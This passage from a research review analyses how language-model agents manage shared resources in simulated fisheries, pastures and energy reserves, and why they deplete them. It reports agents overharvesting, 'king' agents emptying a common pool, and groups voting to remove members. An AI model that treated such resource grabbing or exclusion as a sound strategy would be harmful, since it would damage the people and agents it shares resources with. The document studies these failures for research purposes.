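| GPT-4o | 12 and 12 | 6.6 and 4.0 | 9.2 and 2.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 and 12 | 2.0 and 2.8 | 5.8 and 2.8 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 9.6 and 10.5 | 10.2 and 2.3 | 1.0 and 3.8 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 and 10.2 | 3.2 and 4.4 | 3.6 and 3.0 |

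Discussion seems to have greatly helped GPT-4o on the river and Claude-3 Opus on the pasture. On the river, however, Claude-3 Opus's groups collapsed in the first month of every run with discussion but lasted nearly four months without it. Discussion can't have caused those collapses, because it starts only after the first harvest. The difference must come from chance or another change, such as the wording of the rules, and the same could be true of other entries in the table.

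Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo classify every message the agents sent. It labelled 54 per cent as negotiation, 45 per cent as information and only 1 per cent as relational, a category that includes excuses and punishment. A human checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 72. In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit at or below the threshold. They therefore seem to sustain the resource mainly by agreeing on a limit and hardly ever by threatening one another.

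An agreement of this kind gives each agent a reason to expect restraint from the others. It can also spread one agent's correct calculation to the rest. In one of the mixed groups run by Curvo and colleagues, a GPT-4o-mini agent that had just taken 20 tons replied to the others that the lake would not recover fast enough if everyone did the same. It then offered to keep to 10 tons if they did too. The reply suggests that the discussion corrected the agent's view of what such catches would do to the lake, and the offer suggests that its restraint depended on what it expected of the others.

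Yuan and colleagues tried to improve coordination in GovSim without discussion or the universalization sentence, and compared two sets of reasoning instructions. Agents that predicted the others' harvests and responded to their predictions collected 207 units as a group. Agents that worked out how to divide the resource and then took their own share collected 400. The maximum in standard GovSim is 600. Guessing what the others will do seems to be less useful than having a rule that every agent can work out. But the instructions for dividing the resource also state that whatever one agent takes is lost to the rest, so they may have improved the agents' foresight too.

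### A greedy newcomer

In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents had the first three months to set up a sustainable routine before a fifth joined them. The newcomer had not seen the earlier months. Its prompt included the line "You don't care if in the future there is no fish in the lake" and described it as willing to take risks and break the rules to make money.

GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3 per cent (8 of 15 runs) to 33.3 per cent (5 of 15), a difference that could easily be chance. Its average survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. All five successes were in the fishery, where the group survived every run with or without the newcomer. In the pasture and the river, the group failed every run, lasting 4.4 and 3.4 months on average.

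The paper also reports that the average gain fell by almost half, but the figures behind this are not comparable with those from the ordinary runs. They include gains of about 12 units per agent for pastures and rivers that collapsed, even though a resource that starts at 100 units and ends below 5 must have yielded at least 95, or 19 for each of five agents.

The experiment tests whether a group can cope with a member that cares little about the future. The newcomer's low concern came from its prompt, so its greed isn't evidence of how much weight an ordinary GPT-4o agent gives to later months. In one run that Piatti and colleagues show in detail, the group coped. The newcomer took a large harvest in month four and then cut back after talking to the others, so a prompt that asks for indifference to the future evidently doesn't fix an agent's behaviour permanently.

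The comparison also changes several things at once. The newcomer is greedy and doesn't know the group's routine, and the original four agents' prompts have a new line about caring for their village. Testing a newcomer that isn't greedy but also doesn't know the routine would show how much of the damage came from not knowing the local limit.

### Instructing agents to consider the future

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, based their agents' instructions on a psychological questionnaire that measures how much people consider the future consequences of their actions. Five of its 12 statements are about long-term thinking and seven are about short-term thinking. The researchers rewrote these as descriptions of the agent's character and added either the long-term or the short-term set to its prompt.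 A third group of agents had only the goal of earning as much as possible.

They tested Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B in a game with two orchards, each with room for five apples. Two agents had 50 turns, and in each turn they could pick an apple, wait or move to the other orchard. The chance that a new apple grew in an orchard each turn equaled the fraction of its apples that remained, so an empty orchard never recovered. Over 20 runs per condition, agents with only the earnings goal soon stripped both orchards and so earned little. The short-term description made them even greedier. With the long-term description, agents waited when apples were running low or went to check the other orchard, and the apples lasted longer.

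Unlike the universalization sentence, the questionnaire does not state a safe harvest or mention apples. The agents must therefore have been able to work out, at least roughly, when to hold back, but had not been doing so. All the agents' prompts also included general advice, some of it about avoiding uncoordinated actions with irreversible effects. This advice increased the pair's reward by 31 points for Llama and 44 for Qwen when the agents had the long-term description. When they had only the earnings goal, it added 8 points for Llama and slightly reduced Qwen's reward. The long-term description may work largely by making an agent act on such advice.

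Nguyen and colleagues also used steering to change the models' behaviour without adding the statements to the prompt. They recorded a model's internal activity while it processed the long-term and short-term statements, and calculated the main direction in which the two sets of recordings differed. They then added a multiple of that direction to the model's activity as it played.

In five-player scenarios modelled on GovSim, they compared this method with steering based on a single pair of sentences about preferring long-term or short-term benefits. They used Llama-3-70B, which had emptied every resource in the first month in Piatti and colleagues' experiments.

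| Scenario | Total harvest, questionnaire | Total harvest, simple sentences | Rounds until depletion, questionnaire | Rounds until depletion, simple sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 289 | 123 | 7 | 4 |
| Pasture | 368 | 111 | 9 | 2 |
| Pollution | 302 | 108 | 10 | 2 |

The poor results of the simple sentences suggest that a general preference for long-term benefits does little by itself. But the questionnaire mixes foresight with how much someone values the future. One statement describes someone who considers how things might be in the future, and another describes someone willing to sacrifice immediate happiness for later outcomes. Steering doesn't separate the two, because the researchers derived the steering direction from both kinds of statement.

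As Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the steering, the apples lasted longer, but beyond a certain point Llama's agents earned less because they left apples on the trees even when picking them was safe. Agents with better foresight should have known when they could pick. At that strength, the steering seems to have made the agents generally reluctant to harvest, which would delay depletion whether or not they understood how apples regrow. Steering separately with the statements about considering the future and those about sacrifice would better test which of the two the agents had been missing.

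## Commons experiments with other rules and larger groups

GovSim's five fishers have equal power, choose their catches at the same time and cannot hold one another to an agreement. Later experiments changed these conditions. In some, one agent moves last and can take whatever remains. In others, the agents pass laws, or as many as 256 of them share one resource. Agents still depleted the resource in many of these experiments, but the changes rule out some explanations that the original game left open.

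### One agent that can take the rest

An agent that moves last knows what the others have taken that month, so it can't take too much out of fear that they will get there first. Borah tested this position in a game called SovSim. Three agents each take up to $30 from a pool of $120, and the fourth sees their choices before it moves. If the fourth agent is a boss, it may also take up to $30. If it is a king, it may take everything that remains. The money left in the pool then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Each agent's score for the month is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what all four left in the pool.

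The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 months for six of the eleven models, with five runs in each version of the game.

| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all eleven | 95% | 65% | 27% |

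Seven of the eleven models failed in every run with a king. The most extreme kings emptied the pool immediately. GPT-4o-mini's kings took an average of $72.60 in the first month.

Suppose the other three take $15 each and leave $75. A king who takes all of it scores 25 points. A king who takes only $15 scores 20 points, 5 for the catch and 15 for the remaining $60, which grows back to $120. Taking everything therefore gains 5 points this month but gives up 20 points in every later month, so it is worthwhile only if the monthly discount factor is below about 0.2. Taking $15 is still better if the king expects the other three to take their full $90 next month, because the king can then take the last $30 for 10 points and score 30 points over the two months instead of 25.

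This leaves a horizon of about one month as the most plausible explanation, but the prompt may have encouraged it. The prompt gives a formula for "Your Payoff This Month" and the number of months left, but no instruction to maximise income over the year. An agent that took this month's score as its objective would not be short-sighted by the definition used here. But the formula can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini limited what it took under the same formula when it played as one of four equals. The word "king" doesn't seem to be responsible. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool in every run and GPT-4o still sustained it.

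People behaved very differently in the laboratory experiment by Cox, Ostrom and Walker from which Borah took the rules. The 19 people who played the king took $18.16 on average, although they played only one round and so had no future income to protect.

GPT-4o's kings seem to have planned ahead. They took modest amounts for eleven months and about $75 in the twelfth and last, when they wrote in their reasoning that regrowth no longer mattered.

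Expectations about others probably explain more of what the subordinate agents did. In GPT-5's games with a boss, the three workers first took more than their fair share in month 12, when restraint no longer had any value. With a king, they did so by about the second month, and Borah reports that they reasoned that cooperation was futile when nothing restrained the king. The pool lasted less than four months on average in the games with a king. The model and payoff formula were the same in both games, so a fixed discount factor can't account for the difference. Limiting the boss to $30 was enough to make the workers behave patiently.

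### Fishers who make their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a GovSim variant called GovSim-SelfGovern lets all five fishers set such limits themselves. After each month's catch, the agents talk and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, tax or support members, or remove someone from the group. The software tries each law on a copy of the game and shows the voters its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs every month until the agents repeal it.

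Each fisher also needs seven tons a month to live. A fisher who catches less draws on savings, and one without enough savings starves and leaves the game for good. A run counts as a success if the lake lasts 12 months and nobody starves. Removing a member by law doesn't count as starvation.

Rehm, who designed the game, tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, with five runs per model in each condition. In the easiest condition, the lake always holds 100 tons, so it can supply 50 tons a month to fishers who need only 35. The groups succeeded in 21 of 40 runs (52.5 per cent) without laws and in 30 of 40 (75.0 per cent) with them. This is only suggestive evidence that laws help, because the p-value for the difference rises from 0.035 to 0.21 after correction for the study's six comparisons.

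Laws made the largest difference for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without laws, its groups failed every run and exhausted the lake in less than three months on average. With laws, they succeeded in four runs out of five. The most common proposals were caps on catches. A cap that applies to everyone gives each fisher a reason to expect the others to hold back, so the improvement suggests that distrust contributed to the earlier failures. But a cap also lets every fisher know what a safe catch is, much as the universalization sentence did in GovSim, so the improvement may also come from better foresight. Announcing the same limit without enforcing it would help to separate these explanations.

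Mistral Large 3 failed in the opposite way. Without laws, its groups never exceeded the sustainable catch, and the lake lasted all year in every run. Yet on average fewer than two of the five fishers survived to the end, and the rest starved even though the lake could have fed all five.

### Saving for a smaller lake

The second condition is a better test of anticipation. The lake's capacity falls from 100 tons to 85, then to 70 and finally to 65, where it stays. If the fishers take half the lake's capacity each month, they get 50, 42.5 and 35 tons in the first three months and 32.5 tons in each of the other nine. That adds up to 420 tons, exactly what five fishers need for a year. They can all survive only if they save 22.5 tons from the first two months to cover a shortage of 2.5 tons in each of the last nine.

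Five fishers can exhaust a lake in about four months by each taking half a ton too much per month. If they take 35 tons a month from a lake that starts with 65 tons of fish, the 30 tons left after the first month grow back to 60. The stock grows back to only 50 tons after the second month and 30 after the third, which is less than the group's monthly catch.

Only 2 of 40 groups succeeded without laws, and 2 of 40 succeeded with them. Laws made the games last slightly longer, 8.6 months on average instead of 7.4.

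GPT-5.4 Mini's results show how restraint can be mistaken for foresight. In the constant lake without laws, its fishers took exactly 35 tons a month between them and succeeded in every run. In the shrinking lake, they failed every run, and the lake was exhausted in month eight each time. Taking only what one needs is a good rule while the lake stays the same size, but an agent can follow it without considering the next month. In the shrinking lake, planning ahead required fishing more in the early months and storing the surplus.

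This failure has several possible explanations. None of the live-game prompts printed in the paper includes a statement that capacity will fall. The agents can see the current capacity and may notice the decline, but they would have to guess how far it will go, so their failure doesn't show that they would ignore a forecast. Many groups also overfished, catching more than the sustainable level in more than half the months. Distrust is a weaker explanation for not saving than for overfishing, because other fishers can't freely take a member's savings as they can take fish left in the lake. Repeating the experiment with the whole capacity schedule in the prompt would show whether the agents lacked information or failed to use it.

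### Removing members instead of saving

In the harshest condition, capacity falls to 56 tons, so the sustainable catch is 28 tons, enough for four fishers but not five. With laws, only 1 of 40 groups succeeded. When Rehm turned on extended reasoning, 11 of 40 succeeded.

All 11 successful groups had reduced their membership, so their success is not evidence of better planning for lean months. Once one fisher leaves, the other four need exactly the 28 tons that the lake supplies and don't have to save anything. Extended reasoning did not increase the total catch. Agents using it passed about 30 per cent of proposed laws to remove members, compared with 3 per cent without it. Recognising that the lake can't feed five takes some foresight, so the result is consistent with limited foresight being part of the problem, but it provides no evidence that reasoning makes agents save. The groups also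 tended to shrink more than necessary. Where the lake lasted all year, about two fishers remained on average, although it could have fed four.

Another version started the community with 100 tons in a shared treasury, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. Eleven groups succeeded in this version too, but ten of them kept all five members. By the same count as before, the lake falls about 40 tons short over the year, so the treasury held more than twice the shortfall. Some agents could evidently share out a reserve they had not built up themselves, but all 11 successes came from three of the eight models.

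Timing seems to matter too. All seven groups that removed someone within the first three months succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until month seven or later, though the groups that acted early may have been doing better anyway. Rehm likens the pattern to the energy study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which agents impatiently drained a shared reserve instead of planning ahead.

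A separate voting experiment tested more directly whether agents care less about harm that comes later. Rehm took one removal law from the simulations and varied both when it would take effect and whether the ballot named the person it would remove.

| | Removal now | Removal later |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot names the person | 9.3% approve | 33.0% approve |
| Ballot names nobody | 15.0% approve | 55.0% approve |

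Voters were much more willing to approve a removal when it was delayed, even when they knew who would be removed. In an earlier round of the experiment, about two thirds of voters mentioned the removal when explaining their vote on the delayed, unnamed version, so they hadn't simply overlooked the harm. Agents may discount later harm, but the delayed removal would happen only if the stock fell to 10 tons, so voters may also have thought it would never happen. A law certain to remove the same person three months later would separate the effect of delay from that of uncertainty.

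How much weight agents give their own survival also depends heavily on the prompt. In another set of ballots, where the lake could feed only four, agents voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent. The duty note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded through the community's survival, so its effect can't be attributed to values alone.

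### Groups of up to 256

These simulations call a model for every decision, so large groups require many calls. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead asked each model to describe a complete strategy in ordinary language and then turn it into a program, which played the whole game without calling the model again. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, game and attitude. Half the prompts asked for strategies that were "selfish" or a similar word, such as "opportunistic", and the other half used words such as "altruistic" and "collective".

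In their common-pool game, each player chooses between restrained and intensive extraction in each of 20 rounds. With *n* players and a stock of *S*, a restrained player gets *S*/2*n* and an intensive one gets *S*/*n*. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains and the stock grows back completely. If everyone extracts intensively in the same round, nothing remains.

Selfishness is much more profitable in a large group than in a small one. Suppose one player always extracts intensively and the others always hold back. In a group of four, the stock shrinks by more than half over time, and the heavy extractor earns about 15 per cent more over the 20 rounds than it would have by holding back. In a group of 64, the stock hardly changes and the heavy extractor earns almost twice as much. A player that wants only its own income can therefore overuse this resource even with perfect foresight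 and no impatience, because most of the loss falls on others.

Willis and colleagues tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, mixing selfish and collective strategies from the same model in different proportions. When every player used a collective strategy, Claude's and GPT's strategies achieved high total rewards at every group size. Rewards fell as selfish strategies became the majority, and they fell further in larger groups. The rules and models stayed the same while the requested attitude changed, so this result supports value weighting, specifically the weight given to other players, as a cause of depletion.

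Gemini's results fit that explanation less well. Its strategies did well in every mixture of four players, but in groups of 64, even groups made up entirely of collective strategies scored only 50 per cent, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible total reward to 100 for the best. The strategies may have required too much cooperation from others before cooperating themselves, or may have reacted badly to changes in the stock. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

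Claude's selfish strategies tended to extract heavily at first and hold back later, when the stock was likely to be low. This looks more like reacting to damage than preventing it. Selfish strategies from all three models almost always extracted intensively in the last round, but that was a sensible choice because the players knew the game would end.

All three models were run at low reasoning effort to save money, and they could not revise a strategy after it failed. The wording was also not entirely reliable, because in the common-pool game the strategies written for the word "collective" itself were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial".

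### Copying whoever earns most

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on one model and one attitude. After playing several games, each user compared earnings with another user chosen at random and was more likely to switch to the other user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. They repeated this for 2,000 generations, with groups of either 4 or 64.

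In the common-pool game, groups of four ended up earning 91 per cent of the possible reward, and 56 per cent of users had collective assistants. In groups of 64, those figures were 15 and 19 per cent. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of restrained players, who then earn more than players in depleted groups, so others copy them. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of restrained players, so its selfish players earn more than the restrained players beside them, even as the whole group becomes poorer.

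This depletes the resource even though no agent is short-sighted. Each assistant follows its instructions and each user copies what seems to work, but nobody compares the current population with one in which everyone had held back. In the simulation, users choose by earnings alone, so the result shows a risk but can't predict how quickly real users would behave this way.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let agents learn from one another while fishing. The agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, may pay to punish someone, see how some of the others have fared, and vote on a shared norm written in ordinary language. Nobody tells them how fish regrow or how effort turns into income, so they have to infer both from what happens. A run lasts 50 rounds unless the stock collapses or an agent starves first.

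Gupta and colleagues tested two kinds of learning, imitating successful peers and voting on a norm, by removing one or both from groups of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average. Imitation alone increased the average to only about 18 rounds, while voting alone increased it to 27. Among groups that began with selfish norms, voting alone brought the average to 38 rounds. The researchers suggest that agents may imitate short-term winners. The fisher with the highest recent income has often fished the hardest, and the damage to the stock may not yet be visible.

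Voting on a norm gives agents a reason to expect similar behaviour from one another, so its success is evidence that expectations are part of the explanation. But voting also lets them share what they have learned about the lake, which would help even if they trusted each other completely. The benefit varied between models. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 17 rounds, while the other two models' groups averaged 32. Because the agents have to discover how the fish regrow, an early collapse may reflect missing information rather than a failure to plan with what they knew.

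The effect of the agents' starting norms depended on how quickly the fish regrew and on the model. When fish regrew slowly, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they began with altruistic norms, such as preserving the lake for future generations. Groups of smaller models tended to collapse early whatever norms they began with. When fish regrew quickly, groups of smaller models often lasted longer with selfish norms, because altruistic groups sometimes fished too little and starved.

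## Comparing agents with patient and impatient optimisers

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how self-interested optimisers would manage a shared, simulated energy reserve, and compared the results with those of language models. The models drained the reserve under conditions in which patient optimisers would have sustained it, and their outcomes resembled those of impatient optimisers. But agents that never weigh the future could produce nearly the same outcomes.

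### Four households and a shared reserve

Each run has four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each copy manages the electricity of a prosumer, a user that also generates power. Each prosumer has a surplus of 7.25 kWh every day and needs 10 kWh every night, including 3 kWh of flexible demand that it can switch off. It has its own 10 kWh battery, which starts with 2.5 kWh.

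In every round, the agent decides how much of the surplus to store in its battery, how much to give to the shared reserve, how much to request from the reserve at night and how much flexible demand to switch off. The software uses the prosumer's own battery before the reserve. If the four agents' requests exceed what the reserve holds, the software reduces them all by the same proportion, and the utility grid supplies the rest at a high price, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call fallback energy.

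In the prompt, each agent's objective is to keep its own electricity supply going throughout the run. This means meeting its fixed demand, limiting fallback energy and switched-off demand, and saving some battery charge for later. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use reduces the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve or help the other agents. The agents can't communicate. They see the current state of the reserve but no record of earlier rounds, and they aren't told that the run ends after 24 rounds.

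A prosumer that stores its whole surplus is 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four together need 11 kWh a round from the reserve. On the first night they need only 1 kWh, because their batteries already hold some charge.

### How the reserve regrows

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. If it contains *S* kWh at the start of a round and has a capacity of *K*, it gains

*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*),

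where *r* is the regeneration rate. Under this logistic rule, the reserve gains nothing when it is empty or full and gains the most when it is half full. The peak is *rK*/4. At a rate of 0.611, a reserve with 30 kWh in it gains 9.17 kWh, one with 15 kWh gains 6.9, and one with 5 kWh gains only 2.8. Heavy use also wears down the capacity, but slowly.

The main experiment varied only the regeneration rate. Peak regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round, while the prosumers' combined need stayed at 11 kWh. Even at the lowest rate, they were only 1.83 kWh short in total, or 0.46 kWh each. Each could have covered its share by switching off less than a sixth of its flexible demand.

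Another condition combined fast regrowth with greater need. The prosumers needed 16.2 kWh and peak regrowth was 13.5 kWh, the same ratio as 11 to 9.17.

### When the groups drained it

The main measure is the reserve gap. The reserve regrows fastest at half its current capacity, and the gap is its average shortfall below that level at the end of each night, as a fraction of the level. A reserve that never ends a night below the level scores 0, and one that is always empty scores 1. The table gives the average of ten runs, with peak regrowth and need in kWh a round.

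| Model | Regrowth 13.75, need 11 | Regrowth 11, need 11 | Regrowth 10, need 11 | Regrowth 9.17, need 11 | Regrowth 13.5, need 16.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |

The groups had almost no deficit while regrowth could cover their need, but a clear one once it could not. For each model, the deficit was larger in every run with scarce energy than in any run where regrowth equalled need.

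With regrowth at 9.17 kWh, 29 of the 30 groups effectively emptied the reserve, leaving 0.5 kWh or less at the end of a night. Grok's groups first did so in round 14 on average, Gemini's in round 17 and GPT's in round 20. An empty reserve can't regrow by itself, and none of the groups gave it enough of their own surplus to restore it. Most of the harm therefore came late, with 93 to 99 per cent of the fallback energy used in the second half of the run, depending on the model.

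Judged by the objective in the prompt, Grok's groups were short-sighted, because the cuts they avoided early on led to much larger losses later. After the reserve ran out, they still needed 11 kWh a night from it, or more than 100 kWh over the rest of the run. They bought only 28 kWh of fallback energy, so they must have switched off most of the remainder. If they had switched off 1.83 kWh a night between them from the start, they would have given up about 45 kWh in total and still had a reserve.

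The results from the easier conditions don't show foresight, because when regrowth covers need, an agent can take whatever it needs each night and never harm the reserve. GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in the same way in the fishing game with laws, where its groups took exactly what they needed to live and failed once the lake began to shrink.

### The planner and the self-interested optimiser

To find out whether the groups could have avoided this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues turned the prompt's objective into a formula. A prosumer loses 1 point for each kWh of fallback energy and half a point for each kWh of switched-off demand. A discount factor gives losses in later rounds less weight. In this formula, the reserve matters only for the electricity it will supply.

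The social-planner benchmark chooses one policy for all four prosumers to minimise their total cost. In the open-access benchmark, each prosumer minimises only its own cost, taking the others' policies as given. The computer searches for a stable outcome by starting with a few policies and repeatedly adding any that would improve a prosumer's result by more than about 5 per cent. It stops when it can't find one.

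At a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks had a reserve gap of zero in every condition, so restraint was possible even if the prosumers didn't care about one another. At 0.90, the planner still kept the reserve in all four main conditions, but self-interested prosumers drained it whenever regrowth fell short of need. In this model, prosumers drain the reserve only if they are both impatient and indifferent to one another.

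Discounting compounds, so the difference between discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90 is larger than it may seem. The weight given to a future loss halves in about 13 rounds at 0.95 and in less than seven at 0.90.

| Discount factor in the open-access benchmark | Gap with regrowth 10, need 11 | Gap with regrowth 9.17, need 11 | Gap with regrowth 13.5, need 16.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
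| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.000 |
| 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In both main scarcity conditions, GPT's average gap falls between the benchmark's results for discount factors of 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's falls between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's is close to the result for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like "impatient optimisers", but only in their effect on the reserve. They state that the comparison does not estimate a discount factor inside the models, and that limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same result.

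### A rule that ignores the future

The last column of the table counts against the idea that each model has a characteristic discount factor. With fast regrowth and greater need, the models' gaps were 0.630 to 0.717, but the benchmark's gap is only 0.193 even with a discount factor of 0.90. A factor that fits a model in the main experiment predicts far too little depletion in this condition.

A much simpler rule fits Grok in all of these conditions, in which every prosumer stores its whole surplus, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts, and requests exactly what it still needs each night. With this rule, the study's equations give the following gaps.

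| | Regrowth 10, need 11 | Regrowth 9.17, need 11 | Regrowth 13.5, need 16.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosumers who always request what they need | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Open access at 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |

Like Grok, the rule also leaves no gap in the two conditions where regrowth covers need. Over the first 12 rounds with regrowth at 9.17 kWh, it predicts that the four prosumers would request an average of 1.11 times the peak regrowth, the same figure that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report for Grok.

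An agent can follow this rule without considering the future. It might do so because it considers only tonight, because it considers later nights but cares little about them, or because it expects the other three to follow the rule.

The rule also explains why Grok matches the benchmark at 0.90. In the main scarcity conditions, self-interested prosumers with that factor evidently take everything they need, so their reserve follows the same path as Grok's. Prosumers with a factor of 0.5 or 0 would do the same, because the software caps requests at what they need. The match with 0.90 is therefore consistent with both moderate impatience and complete indifference to the future. The researchers didn't try a factor below 0.90.

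GPT and Gemini don't fit the rule as closely. GPT's groups requested slightly less than they needed in the early rounds, which delayed depletion. Gemini's groups requested 1.48 times the peak regrowth, or about 13.6 kWh a round. They would have needed only 11 kWh if they had stored their whole surplus, so they can't have stored all of it. They may have given some to the reserve and then drawn it out again, so a large request isn't necessarily greedy.

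Results for these two models also varied a lot from run to run, with standard deviations of about 0.11. An average that matches a factor of 0.91 might come from four agents that are all slightly impatient, or from a mix of runs where the agents were careful and runs where they were not.

### Patient agents can look impatient

An agent with poor foresight can look impatient. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) models agents who value the future as much as the present but can only estimate what it will bring. Their estimates are right on average but become noisier the further ahead they look. A sensible agent gives a noisy estimate less weight and relies more on what such outcomes are usually worth. It therefore responds less to distant events, as if it were discounting them.

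If the variance of the noise grows steadily with time, an outcome *t* periods away gets a weight of 1/(1 + α*t*), where α is the variance added per period divided by the overall variance of such outcomes. With α at 0.1, an outcome one period away gets a weight of 0.91, which looks like a discount factor of about 0.9. But this agent isn't impatient, and it would act patiently with a better forecast.

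Gabaix and Laibson predict that such agents will discount less when they have more time to think. Gemini's results fit this prediction. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised its reasoning effort in the condition with regrowth at 9.17 kWh, its gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. On the benchmark, its discount factor would have risen from about 0.91 to almost 0.93. The extra reasoning seems more likely to have helped Gemini predict what would happen to the reserve than to have made it give later rounds more weight.

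The other models did not improve. GPT's gap went from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, and both changes could easily be chance. Grok's result is weak evidence about the value of reasoning, and weaker than GPT's, because changing the effort setting may have had little effect on how much Grok reasoned. The Decoder's *xAI drops Grok 4.3 with steep price cuts* describes the model as reasoning before every answer by default, and Grok had the same output limit at both levels of effort.

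The agents may also have misunderstood how the reserve regrows, possibly because of the prompt, which describes the renewable source as giving "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true while the reserve is more than half full, but below that level the inflow shrinks as the reserve empties.

Suppose an agent takes the description literally. Its first prompt shows an inflow of 9.17 kWh for a half-full reserve, and it knows that a full reserve gets none. If it draws a straight line through those two points, it will expect the inflow to reach 11 kWh when the reserve falls to 24 kWh. The reserve would then settle at that level, and everyone could take what they need indefinitely. An agent that believes this has no reason to hold back, however patient it is.

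The agents see the expected inflow for each round, so they could notice that it is low, but without a record of earlier rounds they can't see it falling. The warning about heavy use doesn't correct the mistake either, because it concerns the reserve's capacity. In the runs with regrowth at 9.17 kWh, capacity fell by only 5 to 7 kWh out of 60, while regrowth fell to zero.

An agent's beliefs about the length of the run also matter. The benchmarks assume that the game continues forever, whereas the agents know only that it will end at some point. An agent that thinks each round has a one in ten chance of being the last should act as if it had a discount factor of 0.90, even if it values every round equally.

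### What the benchmark policies leave out

In both benchmarks, each prosumer gives a fixed fraction of its surplus, switches off a fixed fraction of its flexible demand and requests a fixed fraction of its remaining need in every round. The language models can change their behaviour as the reserve falls, and Grok's groups clearly did so once it was empty.

This restriction affects how patient a prosumer has to be to save the reserve. Suppose one prosumer expects the other three to take everything they need. With regrowth at 9.17 kWh, it can still save the reserve by switching off 1.83 kWh every night, which loses it 0.92 points a round. If it doesn't, the reserve will run out in about round 14. A prosumer that can't change its policy must then buy 2.75 kWh of fallback energy every night, losing 2.75 points each time. Saving the reserve is therefore better if the prosumer's discount factor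 is above about 0.92.

A prosumer able to adapt can instead take everything it needs until the reserve is empty and then switch off 2.75 kWh a night, losing only 1.38 points. With that option, saving would be worthwhile only at a discount factor of just over 0.95, even if the prosumer could wait until the reserve was half full before starting to save. At the 0.95 used in the study, a prosumer that distrusted the others would have little to gain from saving the reserve by itself.

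The open-access result at 0.95 therefore doesn't rule out distrust. Self-interested prosumers hold back in that outcome, but the same game may also have another outcome in which they all take what they need because they expect the others to. The search could not have found an outcome that depends on adapting to an empty reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the search doesn't guarantee the best possible policy or an equilibrium that holds at every level of the reserve.

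The comparison also depends on the assumption that agents are completely self-interested. The planner keeps the reserve at 0.90 and selfish prosumers do not, so an agent that cared somewhat about the others would have to be more impatient than a selfish one to cause the same depletion. A single reserve gap is therefore not enough to estimate both how much weight an agent gives to the future and how much it gives to others.

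### Three models from the cheaper end of the market

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes GPT-5.4-mini as one of the company's "most capable small models", and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026) presents that model as the fastest and most cost-efficient in its series. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* listed Grok-4.3 as xAI's latest flagship in May 2026, although The Decoder reported that it scored well behind the flagships of OpenAI and Anthropic on a general index of ability. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that xAI's successor company released Grok 4.5 in July.

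The study therefore doesn't establish how the strongest models would manage the reserve. Grok had the largest gaps despite being its developer's flagship, so a more prominent model isn't necessarily more careful. But Gemini improved with more reasoning, which is a reason to expect at least some stronger models to do better.

### One agent, a forecast and a conversation

The most useful next experiment would give a single agent its own reserve a quarter of the size, holding 15 kWh. The reserve would regrow by at most 2.29 kWh a round, while the agent would need 2.75 kWh. If the agent drained it, distrust or indifference to others couldn't be the reason. Moxnes found that people can also fail this kind of test when they manage fish stocks alone.

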